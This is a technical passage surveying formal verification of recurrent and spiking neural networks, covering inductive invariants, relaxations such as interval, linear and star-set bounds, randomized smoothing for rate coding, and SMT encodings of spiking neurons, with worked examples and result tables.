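In a layer with several memory units, the bounds depend on one another. In an example by Jacoby and colleagues, one neuron computes ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − x), where m₁ is its own memory and m₂ is that of its neighbour. With slopes of 8 for m₁ and 0 for m₂, the new value is at most 3 + 8(t−1), which is below 8t, so the first bound passes. But m₂ can be positive, so its slope has to rise, say to 2. The new value can then be as large as 3 + 10(t−1). At t = 4 that is 33, above the limit of 32, and the first bound fails. (Jacoby and colleagues place the failure within three steps, but at t = 3 the value is at most 23 and the limit is 24.)

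Binary search on one slope at a time can oscillate in this situation. RnnVerify instead uses a MILP solver to find all the slopes in a layer at once, minimizing the total distance between upper and lower bounds. The solver returns a valid set or reports that none exists. If α and t were both unknown, the constraints would contain their product, so the MILP has separate constraints for each value of t and grows with T. But it covers only one layer, and Jacoby and colleagues never found it to be the slowest part. If the final query fails, the tool requires each bound to be tighter by a small amount and solves the MILP again. For networks with several recurrent layers, RnnVerify repeats this process one layer at a time, using the bounds on earlier layers as input ranges for later ones.

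### What RnnVerify proved

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. On a small network with a single hidden layer, RnnVerify settled a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had no answer after 24 hours. This is the clearest evidence that an invariant proof need not take longer as T grows. The comparison does not include Hosseini and Lomuscio's shared encoding, which came three years later.

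The main experiment used six larger networks of about 220 neurons each. Most of the neurons are in five layers without memory, and only 2 to 8 are memory units. The experiment tested each network on 25 inputs at each T from 2 to 20, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify finished all of them, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It proved 1,919 (67%) and left 931 inconclusive. Inductive queries took about 85% of the time.

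The rate varies widely between the networks. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify settled for each of four values of T, and the total over all 19 values.

| Memory units | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Total of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 + 2 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 + 2 in a second layer | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
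| 4 + 4 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Half of the proofs come from the two smallest networks. When a layer had 8 memory units, the method proved almost nothing beyond two steps. Recurrent networks used in practice often have hundreds of units per layer, so the 180-step result is little evidence that the method would work on them.

Each query also checked a narrow property: whether the second-highest-scoring label could catch up with the winner when every input value may change by up to 0.01 at each step. A third label could still overtake both, so proving full robustness among 20 speakers takes 19 queries per input. The original inputs were 40 numbers that stayed the same at every step, unlike real speech. Constant inputs suit the snapshot network, which has one input range for all times. For a real recording, that range would have to cover every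 frame, which would allow changes far larger than 0.01. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the range may also vary with t, linearly or piecewise linearly, but the piecewise form needs additional neurons.

In a few cases, RnnVerify proved a property for some T after failing to prove it for a smaller T, which Jacoby and colleagues attribute to rounding errors in the MILP solver or in Marabou. Anyone relying on an unsat answer should therefore repeat the inductive and final queries in exact arithmetic, which takes much less computation than searching for the slopes again.

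### Bounds that are true but not inductive

The speaker networks' values usually did not grow much over time, but the bounds α(t−1) keep rising. For example, with a recurrent weight of 0.5, the update becomes v = ReLU(x + 0.5m), and with inputs of at most 3 the output never reaches 6. The bound must be zero at t = 1 to satisfy the base case, and the first step can already produce 3, so α must be at least 3. At step 20 the bound then allows a memory of 57 and an output of 31.5. With this template one can prove that the output stays below 16 for up to nine steps, but not for ten.

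With a recurrent weight of 2, no linear bound is inductive at all. The condition that every step preserves the bound is

3 + 2α(t−1) ≤ αt, or equivalently 3 ≤ α(2 − t).

At t = 1 this requires α ≥ 3. At t = 2 it becomes 3 ≤ 0, which no α satisfies. Adding a constant β changes the bound to α(t−1) + β, with β ≥ 0 because the memory starts at zero. The condition is then 3 + β ≤ α(2 − t), which also fails at t = 2.

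Valid linear bounds exist over a fixed horizon. The largest possible outputs are 3, 9, 21, 45 and 93, so over five steps the memory never exceeds 11.25(t−1). The inductive query fails for this bound because at t = 4 the bound allows a memory of 33.75, which can lead to 70.5 at the next step, above the bound of 45. The actual memory at t = 4 is at most 21. The curve 3(2^(t−1) − 1) is inductive, but it is not linear in t. A separate bound for each step would also work, but would require checking every step.

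For a weight w between 1 and 2, a linear bound works for a limited number of steps. The condition is 3 ≤ α(w − (w−1)t), which has a solution only while t is below w/(w−1). With w = 1.1, this covers ten steps. The smallest slope α that works for all ten is 30, which gives a bound of 300 at step 10, although the largest possible output is about 48.

A proof that uses a linear bound can fail for a chain of two neurons even if both recurrent weights are 1. In an appendix, Jacoby and colleagues feed the output of their one-neuron network into a second neuron that adds it to its own memory. They bound the second memory by 9(t−1) over five steps to prove that the output stays below 60. The bound is true, since the second neuron reaches at most 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45. But it does not pass the inductive query, because at t = 4 the first neuron can output 12 and the second memory can be 27, and their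 sum of 39 exceeds the next step's bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes for all five steps is 15, but the final query then allows an output of 75, which is above the limit of 60. The second neuron's maximum grows with the square of t, so a proof needs a quadratic bound or a relation between the two memories.

### Bounds for all time

A bound that does not depend on t can hold at every time step. For the network with weight 0.5, the bound m ≤ 6 is inductive because 3 + 0.5 · 6 = 6. RnnVerify's template can't express this bound because α(t−1) has no constant term. For the original network with weight 1, no such bound can prove the property, because six inputs of 3 produce 18 and the property fails at step 6.

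Gated units have a bound of this kind. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a value between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range never leaves it. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) states this for GRUs with any number of layers and any input. An LSTM's memory can grow larger, but if the inputs are bounded, the gate that multiplies the old memory stays below some number f less than 1. Each step adds at most 1 in magnitude, so a memory that starts within ±1/(1 − f) stays in that range, which is ±10 for f = 0.9. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) derives such a set for LSTMs with several layers. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) uses LSTM invariant sets to weaken an earlier condition under which the starting state's influence fades. These bounds are usually too wide to prove robustness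 on their own, but they give a solver a finite range for the hidden state at every step.

For agents in an environment, the simplest candidate invariant is the safety requirement itself. Hosseini and Lomuscio check whether every action the network might take from a safe state leads to another safe state. If so, a system that starts safe stays safe. Hosseini and colleagues later added two searches for when the requirement alone is not inductive. The upward search starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one step until there are no new ones. The downward search starts with all conceivable states and applies the update repeatedly until every remaining state is safe.

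On the network with weight 0.5, the upward search never finishes, because the largest value goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and keeps approaching 6. The downward search succeeds. If the state is known to lie between 0 and 100, the upper limit falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and 11.875 over four steps and stays below 16 from then on. The first four steps from zero stay below 6, so the output never reaches 16.

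Hosseini and colleagues applied both searches to agents that balance a pole on a cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays within each of four angle limits indefinitely. For a single layer of 32 units, they proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but the search timed out at π/30 and π/10, even though the π/40 result implies both. Trying a stricter property can therefore help when a weaker one times out. As with RNSVerify, these proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

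To check requirements such as "the pendulum eventually stands upright", Hosseini and colleagues look for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, since the system can then repeat the loop forever.

### Invariants with other shapes

A straight-line bound on each unit doesn't capture how the units change together. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) instead uses polytopes, which are regions with flat faces that can express relations such as m₁ + m₂ ≤ 5. The method starts with a polytope P of possible states and computes its image, the states that one step can reach from P. If the image lies inside P, then P is inductive. Otherwise the method pushes the faces of P outwards until it contains the image, and tries again. If P grows into the unsafe region, this attempt fails,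 and the method takes the exact image, which may consist of many polytopes, and tries to build an invariant from those.

Their network has seven neurons and models an experiment in which people watch moving dots and report the direction. It runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy motion signal and 50 of response. An invariant covers only one phase, because the input range changes between phases. The main property was that the network answers correctly if every sample of the signal lies in a given range on one side of zero. With a limit of 100 minutes per range, the invariant method settled 27 of 30 ranges. Zhang and colleagues settled 23 by propagating polytopes without invariants, and the exact mode of NNV, an existing toolbox, settled 19.

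NNV took half a second on each of the three ranges where the invariant method failed. The polytopes for those ranges reached around 100,000 faces within 15 steps, while NNV represents the same regions without listing their faces. On a second property, in which one sample points the wrong way, NNV succeeded on 29 of 48 ranges and the invariant method on 23. Which method is faster therefore depends on whether the number of regions or the number of faces grows first.

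Zhang and colleagues also tried SPACER, the part of Z3 that searches for invariants automatically. It solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours, mostly for exact arithmetic on ever longer fractions. Their own program is faster but uses rounded numbers. They believe the resulting errors, around 10⁻⁸ in one component, are insignificant, and the program's proofs depend on this being true.

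Later work varies the shape of the invariant or the way of checking it, mostly for networks that control another system:

- Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use k-induction as well as partly automated invariant search. A k-induction proof checks the first k steps and then shows that k safe steps in a row always lead to another. This excludes more impossible states than ordinary induction, but it requires k copies of the network.
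- *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) trains a second neural network to represent the invariant, as the set of states where its output is at least zero. A verifier then checks the result, so a badly trained invariant can't cause a false proof.
- *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the inductive query into smaller ones for different tools, and reduces run times from hours or a timeout to seconds. Generating candidate invariants automatically remains future work there.
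- *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes the exact sets of reachable states for ReLU networks in a loop with their environment, without unrolling.

### Why no method settles every case

Given enough time, a solver can always decide a linear property of a ReLU network over a fixed number of steps. The problem becomes undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every recurrent network. Hosseini and colleagues derive this from a 1995 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who showed that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. Whether a network's output ever exceeds a given number can therefore depend on whether some program ever reaches a certain point, which no algorithm can always decide.

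The result assumes exact fractions of unlimited length. A single hidden value can then hold a stack of bits, for example as a fraction in base 4 with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. To add a bit, the network divides the value by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove it, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit. Two such stacks serve as an unlimited memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves related results for networks that have one ReLU layer and fractions as weights, and that assign a weight to every string. No algorithm can always decide whether two of these networks are equivalent or which string has the highest weight. If the string's length is bounded by a polynomial, finding the highest-weighted one is NP-complete.

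A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, is much easier to verify than a recurrent network, but verifying it in the network's place requires knowing that the two match. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) proves that checking this is also undecidable for ReLU networks that assign weights to strings. Undecidability is less clear for agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof of it, which builds a step function out of ReLUs. This is impossible because any finite combination of continuous functions is continuous.

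A program that stores its hidden values as 32-bit numbers has only finitely many states, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it. In principle one could check every state. But the seven neurons in Zhang and colleagues' network have up to 2^224 states, or about 10^67, so in practice someone still has to find an invariant.

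## Bounding the hidden state and the membrane potential with relaxations

Relaxations avoid the case splits of exact solving. The verifier moves a simple region forward one time step at a time, keeping every value the neurons can take inside it. The shape of the region largely determines how many impossible values it also contains, and so how often the verifier raises a false alarm.

### One recurrent step with four kinds of region

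Suppose a neuron computes v = ReLU(x + m), where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the stored value m between 0 and 2. In one step, the state changes by v − m. If the neuron is active, the change is exactly x. If it is inactive, the change is −m, and m is at most 1. The true range of the change is therefore −1 to 1.

Interval bounds keep only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The sum z = x + m lies between −1 and 3, so v lies between 0 and 3, and v − m lies between −2 and 3. The interval for v leaves out the fact that v is large only when m is large.

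Linear bounds keep that connection by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 3, the line 0.75z + 0.75 lies above the ReLU, and z itself lies below it. Substituting x + m for z gives

x ≤ v − m ≤ 0.75x − 0.25m + 0.75,

which allows changes from −1 to 1.5. The choice of lower line matters. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common choice from the CROWN family of verifiers, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Here that is 0.75z, and the lower limit becomes −1.25.

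A polyhedron can keep several lines at once. The lines v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v ≤ 0.75z + 0.75 form a triangle. Ehlers used this relaxation in 2017, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares a newer one with it. The triangle gives the same result as the better pair of lines for v − m, but a better result for 2v − m. Either lower line alone gives a minimum of −2 for 2v − m, while the two together give the true minimum of −1. A verifier that keeps only one lower line can match this by averaging the two, which gives v ≥ 0.5z. Many tools therefore search for the best weighted average.

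A star set describes a region by a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the centre and the directions but not the constraints, so the verifier never has to list the region's faces. At a ReLU, the exact version splits the star in two. In the example, one star has x + m ≥ 0 and v = x + m, and the other has x + m ≤ 0 and v = 0. The first allows changes from −1 to 1 and the second from −1 to 0, so together they give the true range of −1 to 1. The relaxed version keeps one star and adds the triangle's constraints, which raises the upper limit to 1.5 again.

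The exact mode of the NNV toolbox, which Zhang and colleagues compared with their invariant method, uses star sets. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Prokhorov and others, 2023) applies them to recurrent networks. The number of stars can double at every uncertain ReLU in every time step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* instead uses hybrid zonotopes, which represent many pieces as one set by restricting some coefficients to two values. This makes the representation compact, but checking a property can still require a search over those values.

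### The products inside an LSTM

An LSTM multiplies gates by other values, as in sigmoid(x)·tanh(y). This product depends on two variables, so the verifier bounds it between two planes instead of two lines.

Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid then lies between 0.5 and 0.732, and tanh(y) between 0 and 0.762, so intervals place the product between 0 and 0.558. For a lower plane, replace the sigmoid with 0.5 and tanh(y) with the chord 0.76y, which lies below the curve. For an upper plane, replace the sigmoid with 0.732 and tanh(y) with its tangent at y = 0.5. After rounding outwards, this gives

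0.38y ≤ sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) ≤ 0.576y + 0.051.

If the next operation subtracts 0.5y, intervals give a range of −0.5 to 0.558, while the planes give −0.12 to 0.127. The true range is about −0.119 to 0.093. Both planes are flat in the x direction, and tilting them can tighten the relaxation further. A polyhedron or star set represents the product as a new variable constrained by the planes. No finite number of splits makes such a relaxation exact, because the surface stays curved however small the pieces are.

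### From POPQORN to branch-and-bound

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first method with guaranteed bounds for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The method works backward from the output one time step at a time, replacing each nonlinear function with a bounding line or plane, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the whole input sequence. If every input value may change by up to ε, the function's lowest value is its value at the original sequence minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

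The lines at each step depend on the range of the neuron's input at that step, so the method must first bound the earlier steps in the same way. It then runs a binary search over ε to find the largest change it can certify.

Ko and colleagues cut MNIST images into 4, 7 or 14 pieces and fed the network one piece per step. They compared the certified change per value with the change an attack needed to alter the label. The table shows averages for networks with 32 hidden units.

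| Network | Certified change | Change needed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 steps | 0.0190 | 0.2561 |
| Plain, 14 steps | 0.0083 | 0.2891 |
| LSTM, 4 steps | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| LSTM, 14 steps | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The smallest harmful change lies somewhere between the two columns, which differ by a factor of about 13 at 4 steps and more than 30 at 14 steps. The attack needed slightly larger changes on the longer sequences while the certified change halved, which suggests that the bounds loosened as the number of steps grew. On 16 GPUs, 1,000 LSTM inputs took about four hours with 4 steps and a day with 14.

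The method can also bound the change at one step while the others stay fixed. In a question classifier, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest certified change in a question about a location. This may not mean that the classifier is especially sensitive to the word, because a loose bound can also make the certified change small.

PROVER, the polyhedral verifier that Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced, finds the planes more cheaply:

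1. Sample 100 points from the box of possible x and y.
2. Use linear programming to find the plane that lies below the function at all the samples and as close to it as possible.
3. Find the point in the box where the plane rises furthest above the function, and lower the plane by that amount. A formula gives the few candidate points, so no search is needed.
4. Repeat the sampling on four triangles within the box, which yields five valid planes in total.
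5. Use gradient descent to find the weighted average of the five planes that gives the best bound on the final property.

Step 3 makes the plane a sound lower bound, and step 5 keeps it sound because an average of lower bounds is still a lower bound. Anyone reimplementing the method should test step 3 separately, because the lower plane in the paper's printed example is not a lower bound at one corner of its box, where the plane is about −0.29 and the function is about −0.55.

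On a test that changed only the first of seven image pieces, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with the single plane and 348 with the weighted average, while POPQORN took 2,160. Both versions of PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN did. The averaging helped most in networks with several layers. In one two-layer LSTM with changes of up to 0.013, it raised the share of certified images from 39% to 89%.

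Longer sequences remained difficult. With changes of up to 0.01 and one layer of 32 units, PROVER certified 91% of images cut into four pieces but only 63% of those cut into seven. With four pieces and 128 units, it certified 95%, so sequence length mattered more than layer width.

Ryou and colleagues also verified speech classifiers from the raw sound wave onwards, including the squares and logarithms that turn it into frequencies. On spoken digits with a disturbance 80 decibels below the signal, the single-plane version certified 70% of recordings. When they replaced the linear bounds in the sound processing with intervals, the share fell to 20%, so precision lost before the recurrent network can determine whether a recording is certified.

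*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds case splitting to linear bounds. Its method, GenBaB, first tries to prove the property without splitting. If that fails, it picks a neuron, divides its range in two, and computes new bounds for each part, where the curve is straighter. The natural place to split a ReLU is zero. For other functions, GenBaB looks up a precomputed point chosen to make the two relaxations as tight as possible. In an LSTM, the memory feeds both a product and a tanh, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on both.

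The table shows how many inputs each method verified on three LSTMs, with a limit of 300 seconds for the splitting.

| LSTM | PROVER | Linear bounds only | GenBaB | Most that could be verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The figures for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, are low partly because Shi and colleagues had removed every image that a basic version of the bounds could already verify. Most of the improvement over PROVER on these LSTMs came from better linear bounds. Splitting added only two to five verified inputs per network, whereas on one small vision transformer it raised the number from 1 to 49. The comparison leaves out Cert-RNN, a 2021 verifier by Du and others, because Shi and colleagues had not obtained its code.

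GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies linear bounds and splitting together to harder properties, which compare two runs of the same network on different inputs.

State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, differ in how much relaxation they need. In the basic form, the new state is a fixed matrix times the old state plus a fixed matrix times the input. Linear bounds and star sets pass through this update without loss, so only the nonlinear layers between updates need relaxing. Selective models such as Mamba compute the matrices from the input, so their updates multiply variables together, as an LSTM's do, and these products need relaxing too.

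### What the spike threshold does to an interval

The earlier LIF neuron, with γ = 0.5 and θ = 1, now receives a constant input x between 0.5 and 0.6. Its potential is between 0.5 and 0.6 at step 1, between 0.75 and 0.9 at step 2, and between 0.875 and 1.05 at step 3, where it may or may not spike. If it does not spike, its potential stays in the range from 0.875 up to 1. If it spikes, its potential after the reset is between 0 and 0.05.

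A naive interval calculation treats the potential and the spike as unrelated. It subtracts "0 or 1" from "0.875 to 1.05" and gets −0.125 to 1.05. The lower end combines a spike with a potential too low to cause one, and the upper end combines silence with a potential that must cause a spike. The errors then feed into the next step:

| Step | Naive interval before subtraction | After subtraction | Cases with splitting |
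|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 to 1.05 | −0.125 to 1.05 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.438 to 1.125 | −0.563 to 1.125 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.219 to 1.163 | −0.781 to 1.163 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.109 to 1.181 | −0.891 to 1.181 | 6 |

The interval after subtraction approaches −1 to 1.2, although the true potential always stays between 0 and 1. The leak keeps the interval bounded. Without the leak (γ = 1), its width would grow by 1.1 at every further step.

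Limiting the interval to 0 to 1 after each subtraction is sound for this neuron and takes negligible computation. But the potential before the next spike test then ranges from 0.5 to 1.1, so the verifier still allows a spike at every step from step 3 on. This allows four spikes by step 6, while the real neuron spikes at most twice.

Splitting on the spike fixes most of this. The verifier tracks the silent and spiking cases separately, each with its own interval, and splits a case again whenever it can't tell if the neuron spikes. By step 6 it has six cases. Five can occur: no spike, a single spike at step 4, 5 or 6, and spikes at both 3 and 6. The sixth, a spike at step 3 and none at step 6, cannot. The neuron spikes at step 3 only if x is at least 4/7, and its potential at step 6 is then 1.96875x − 0.125, which is at least 1. An interval misses this because it doesn't record how the potential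 depends on x. A star set keeps x as a variable and so rules the case out.

Checking six cases for one neuron takes little computation, but with many uncertain neurons, splitting on every spike brings back the exact verification problem that the relaxation was meant to avoid.

### S-IBP and S-CROWN

In 2022, Liang, Xu and colleagues adapted interval and linear bounds to spiking networks in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, calling the results S-IBP and S-CROWN. Their neuron resets to zero after a spike, so the potential it carries to the next step, before the leak, is z = p(1 − s), where p is the potential before the reset and s is 1 if the neuron spikes and 0 otherwise.

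Let the potential p lie between l and u. If u < θ, the neuron is silent and z = p. If l ≥ θ, it spikes and z = 0. In both cases, this step loses no precision. If l < θ ≤ u, S-IBP allows both values of s and any z from min(0, l) to θ.

S-CROWN bounds the spike in the uncertain case with one of two pairs of lines:

- if u is closer to θ than l is: 0 ≤ s ≤ (p − l)/(θ − l);
- otherwise: (p − θ)/(u − θ) ≤ s ≤ 1.

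S-CROWN bounds the value carried over, z, by (1 − s)l ≤ z ≤ (1 − s)θ. If p is between 0.875 and 1.05 and θ = 1, this becomes 0.875(1 − s) ≤ z ≤ 1 − s, so z is at least 0.875 if the neuron doesn't spike and zero if it does. For the same p, S-IBP bounds z between 0 and 1 whether or not the neuron spikes.

These bounds don't transfer directly to a neuron that subtracts θ, where the remaining potential is p − s and the first pair of lines becomes 0 ≤ s ≤ 8(p − 0.875). At p = 1.05 the upper line reaches 1.4, so p − s can fall to −0.35, a looser bound than the naive −0.125. Keeping both pairs of lines restricts p − s to between 0 and 1, the tightest possible single interval. A polyhedral verifier therefore has a clear advantage at this step, but it must solve a linear program.

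Liang and colleagues used S-CROWN mainly for training. They replaced the ordinary training loss with S-CROWN's lower bound on the output, so that the network learned weights that gave a favourable bound. Before and after this training, they attacked 300 test inputs from each of MNIST, FMNIST (pictures of clothing) and NMNIST (MNIST digits recorded with an event camera). The table shows the strongest attack in each setting.

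| Network | Error without attack, before and after | Error under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.3%, 4.0% | 50.7%, 13.0% |
| FMNIST, convolutional | 10.3%, 16.7% | 52.3%, 34.3% |
| NMNIST, convolutional | 1.3%, 4.3% | 49.0%, 12.0% |
| NMNIST, fully connected | 3.7%, 3.7% | 48.7%, 18.3% |

The largest improvement, 37.7 percentage points on MNIST, came with a 3.7-point drop in accuracy when there was no attack. The gains were smaller for weaker attacks, and on FMNIST the convolutional network's error under the weakest attack rose slightly after retraining, from 19.7% to 22.0%.

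None of these figures is a proved error rate, because a stronger attack might succeed on more inputs. Training computed bounds over only three time steps, while the networks run for ten. With more steps the bounds became too loose to train on, and even three steps made each round of training take 7.7 times as long as usual.

The input sets are another obstacle to a proof. For spike data, the method picks a random fraction of the entries and lets only those change, so the bound does not cover an attacker who chooses different entries. Liang and colleagues conclude that they cannot guarantee robustness for a whole flip budget, which seems too pessimistic for small budgets. A first-layer potential is a weighted sum of input spikes, so up to Δ flips can raise it by at most the sum of the Δ largest increases that single flips can cause. The same calculation applies to the final linear bound if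 all the intermediate bounds hold for the whole budget. The resulting bound would be sound, but perhaps too loose to prove much.

### A statistical guarantee for rate coding

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input, runs the classifier many times and takes the most frequent label, without bounding any neuron. A small change to the input only slightly changes the probability of each noisy version, so a label with a clear lead stays the most frequent. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues noticed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) that rate coding already supplies the noise, since it turns each pixel into T random spikes. *RSC-SNN* (2024) also derives an equivalence between rate coding and randomized smoothing.

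Let q be a lower estimate of the probability that the network gives the leading label. Mukhoty and colleagues prove that this label stays in the lead as long as the changes to all pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to less than

(q − 0.5) / (T · 3^(T−1)).

At T = 4 the divisor is 108. With q = 0.95 the permitted total is about 0.0042, just enough to change one pixel by one of its 255 brightness levels. The network classified 37% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a guarantee of this size, and 25% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. At T = 10 the divisor is 196,830, and the guarantee covers almost no change to the image.

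Mukhoty and colleagues suspect that the divisor can be improved, and a short argument reduces it to T. Suppose we draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and time step, and send a spike if the pixel's brightness exceeds it. If we use the same random numbers for the original and the changed image, a pixel that changes by d spikes differently at a given step with probability d. The probability that any spike differs over T steps is therefore at most T times the total change, and the label probabilities can't shift by more than that. The permitted total change becomes (q − 0.5)/T, or 0.1125 for q = 0.95 and T = 4. This is 27 times as large as before and corresponds to about 28 brightness levels, spread over the pixels in any way. Since q stays the same, the published percentages hold at the larger radius without new experiments.

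Unlike a solver's guarantee, this one is statistical, because q comes from a sample of runs. Mukhoty and colleagues used 100 runs per image and accepted a 1% chance of error. The guarantee also concerns the label the network would give most often over unlimited runs, so a single run on an unchanged image can still give a different label. An SMT proof is certain, but it covers only one spike train and its neighbours.

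Smoothing needs no access to the weights, and the computation it requires grows only with the computation needed to run the network. Mukhoty and colleagues could therefore apply it to a 34-layer network, far larger than current solvers for spiking networks can handle. But the noise reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with T = 4, a rate-coded network classified 79.6% of unaltered images correctly in a single run and 83.2% over ten runs, compared with 92.2% for a network that received the pixel values directly. Under the strongest attack tested, accuracy fell to 0.1% for the direct network and to 37.7% over ten runs for the rate-coded one. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by centring the pixel values around zero and allowing signed spikes, which makes the coding less random.

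## Encoding a spiking network one time step at a time

A relaxation loses precision whenever it doesn't determine whether a neuron spikes. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, by Soham Banerjee, Sumana Ghosh, Ansuman Banerjee and Swarup Kumar Mohalik, introduced an exact encoding that leaves the solver to try both possibilities. For each neuron at each time step, the formula has one real variable for the potential and one variable for the spike, connected by linear constraints. Das calls this kind of formula quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. It is built by adding variables, multiplying them by known numbers, comparing the results, and combining the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A solver can decide any such formula given enough time, so the method is sound and complete for a fixed horizon T.

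### The constraints for one neuron

Take the LIF neuron with γ = 0.5 and θ = 1, and let its input be a constant but unknown number I. Let p(t) be the potential before any subtraction, r(t) what remains afterwards, and s(t) the spike, which is 1 or 0. The neuron starts with r(0) = 0, and each step adds these constraints:

- integration and leak: p(t) = 0.5·r(t−1) + I;
- firing: either p(t) ≥ 1 and s(t) = 1, or p(t) < 1 and s(t) = 0;
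- reset: r(t) = p(t) − s(t).

Only the firing constraint contains a choice. In a layered network, the weighted sum of the previous layer's spikes replaces I. The weights are known numbers, so this sum is linear too.

Substituting one step into the next gives

p(1) = I
p(2) = 1.5·I − 0.5·s(1)
p(3) = 1.75·I − 0.5·s(2) − 0.25·s(1).

Suppose the property is that the neuron stays silent for three steps. The solver looks for a value of I that causes a spike by step 3. The first spike requires I ≥ 1 at step 1, 1.5·I ≥ 1 at step 2 or 1.75·I ≥ 1 at step 3. The last condition is the easiest to meet and requires I ≥ 4/7, or about 0.571. The solver therefore returns unsat if I is between 0.5 and 0.57. If I may be as large as 0.6, it returns sat, with I = 0.6 as one counterexample.

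The unsat answer has a short proof. Multiplying I ≤ 0.57 by 1.75 gives 1.75·I ≤ 0.9975, which contradicts 1.75·I ≥ 1. Multipliers like this exist for every contradictory set of linear inequalities, so if a solver prints them, someone else can check each case by arithmetic.

A reset to zero needs different constraints. The remaining potential is then p(1 − s), as in S-CROWN and *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), and this product of two variables isn't linear. An SMT solver can avoid the product by using the choice it already has, with r = p in the silent case and r = 0 in the spiking case. For MILP, if p lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, four linear constraints have the same effect:

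l(1 − s) ≤ r ≤ u(1 − s) and p − u·s ≤ r ≤ p − l·s.

### How the formula grows with T

A network for the Iris data, which has four measurements and three species, could have, for example, 4 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 3 outputs.

| T | Potentials | Neuron spikes | Input spikes | Combinations of neuron spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 65 | 20 | 2^65 |
| 10 | 130 | 130 | 40 | 2^130 |
| 20 | 260 | 260 | 80 | 2^260 |

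Doubling T doubles the number of variables and squares the number of combinations. Almost none of these combinations can occur, because the network is deterministic and each input spike train produces exactly one of them. If T = 5 and at most one input spike may be flipped, 21 input trains are allowed, so at most 21 of the 2^65 combinations are possible.

The same is true of real-valued inputs. A neuron without leak that receives a constant input I, at least 0 and below 1, has sent ⌊t·I⌋ spikes after t steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Its spike pattern over T steps changes only when I passes a fraction whose denominator is at most T. This gives 10 patterns out of 32 for T = 5, 32 out of 1,024 for T = 10, and 128 out of about a million for T = 20. *Time to Spike?* (Nguyen et al., 2025) analyses how the numbers of steps and layers affect how LIF networks divide their input space.

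The running time therefore depends mostly on how early the solver can discard combinations that can't occur.

### Why thresholds and resets make pruning harder

In a ReLU network, a solver can often find a contradiction while many neurons are still undecided. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.02 and 0.02, its output lies between 0 and 0.02, so leaving it undecided loses little precision. A spiking neuron with a potential between 0.98 and 1.02 could output either 0 or 1. If ten such neurons feed the next one with weights of 1, its input can vary by 10, compared with 0.2 for ten such ReLUs. The solver therefore usually has to decide those spikes before it can conclude anything about the next layer.

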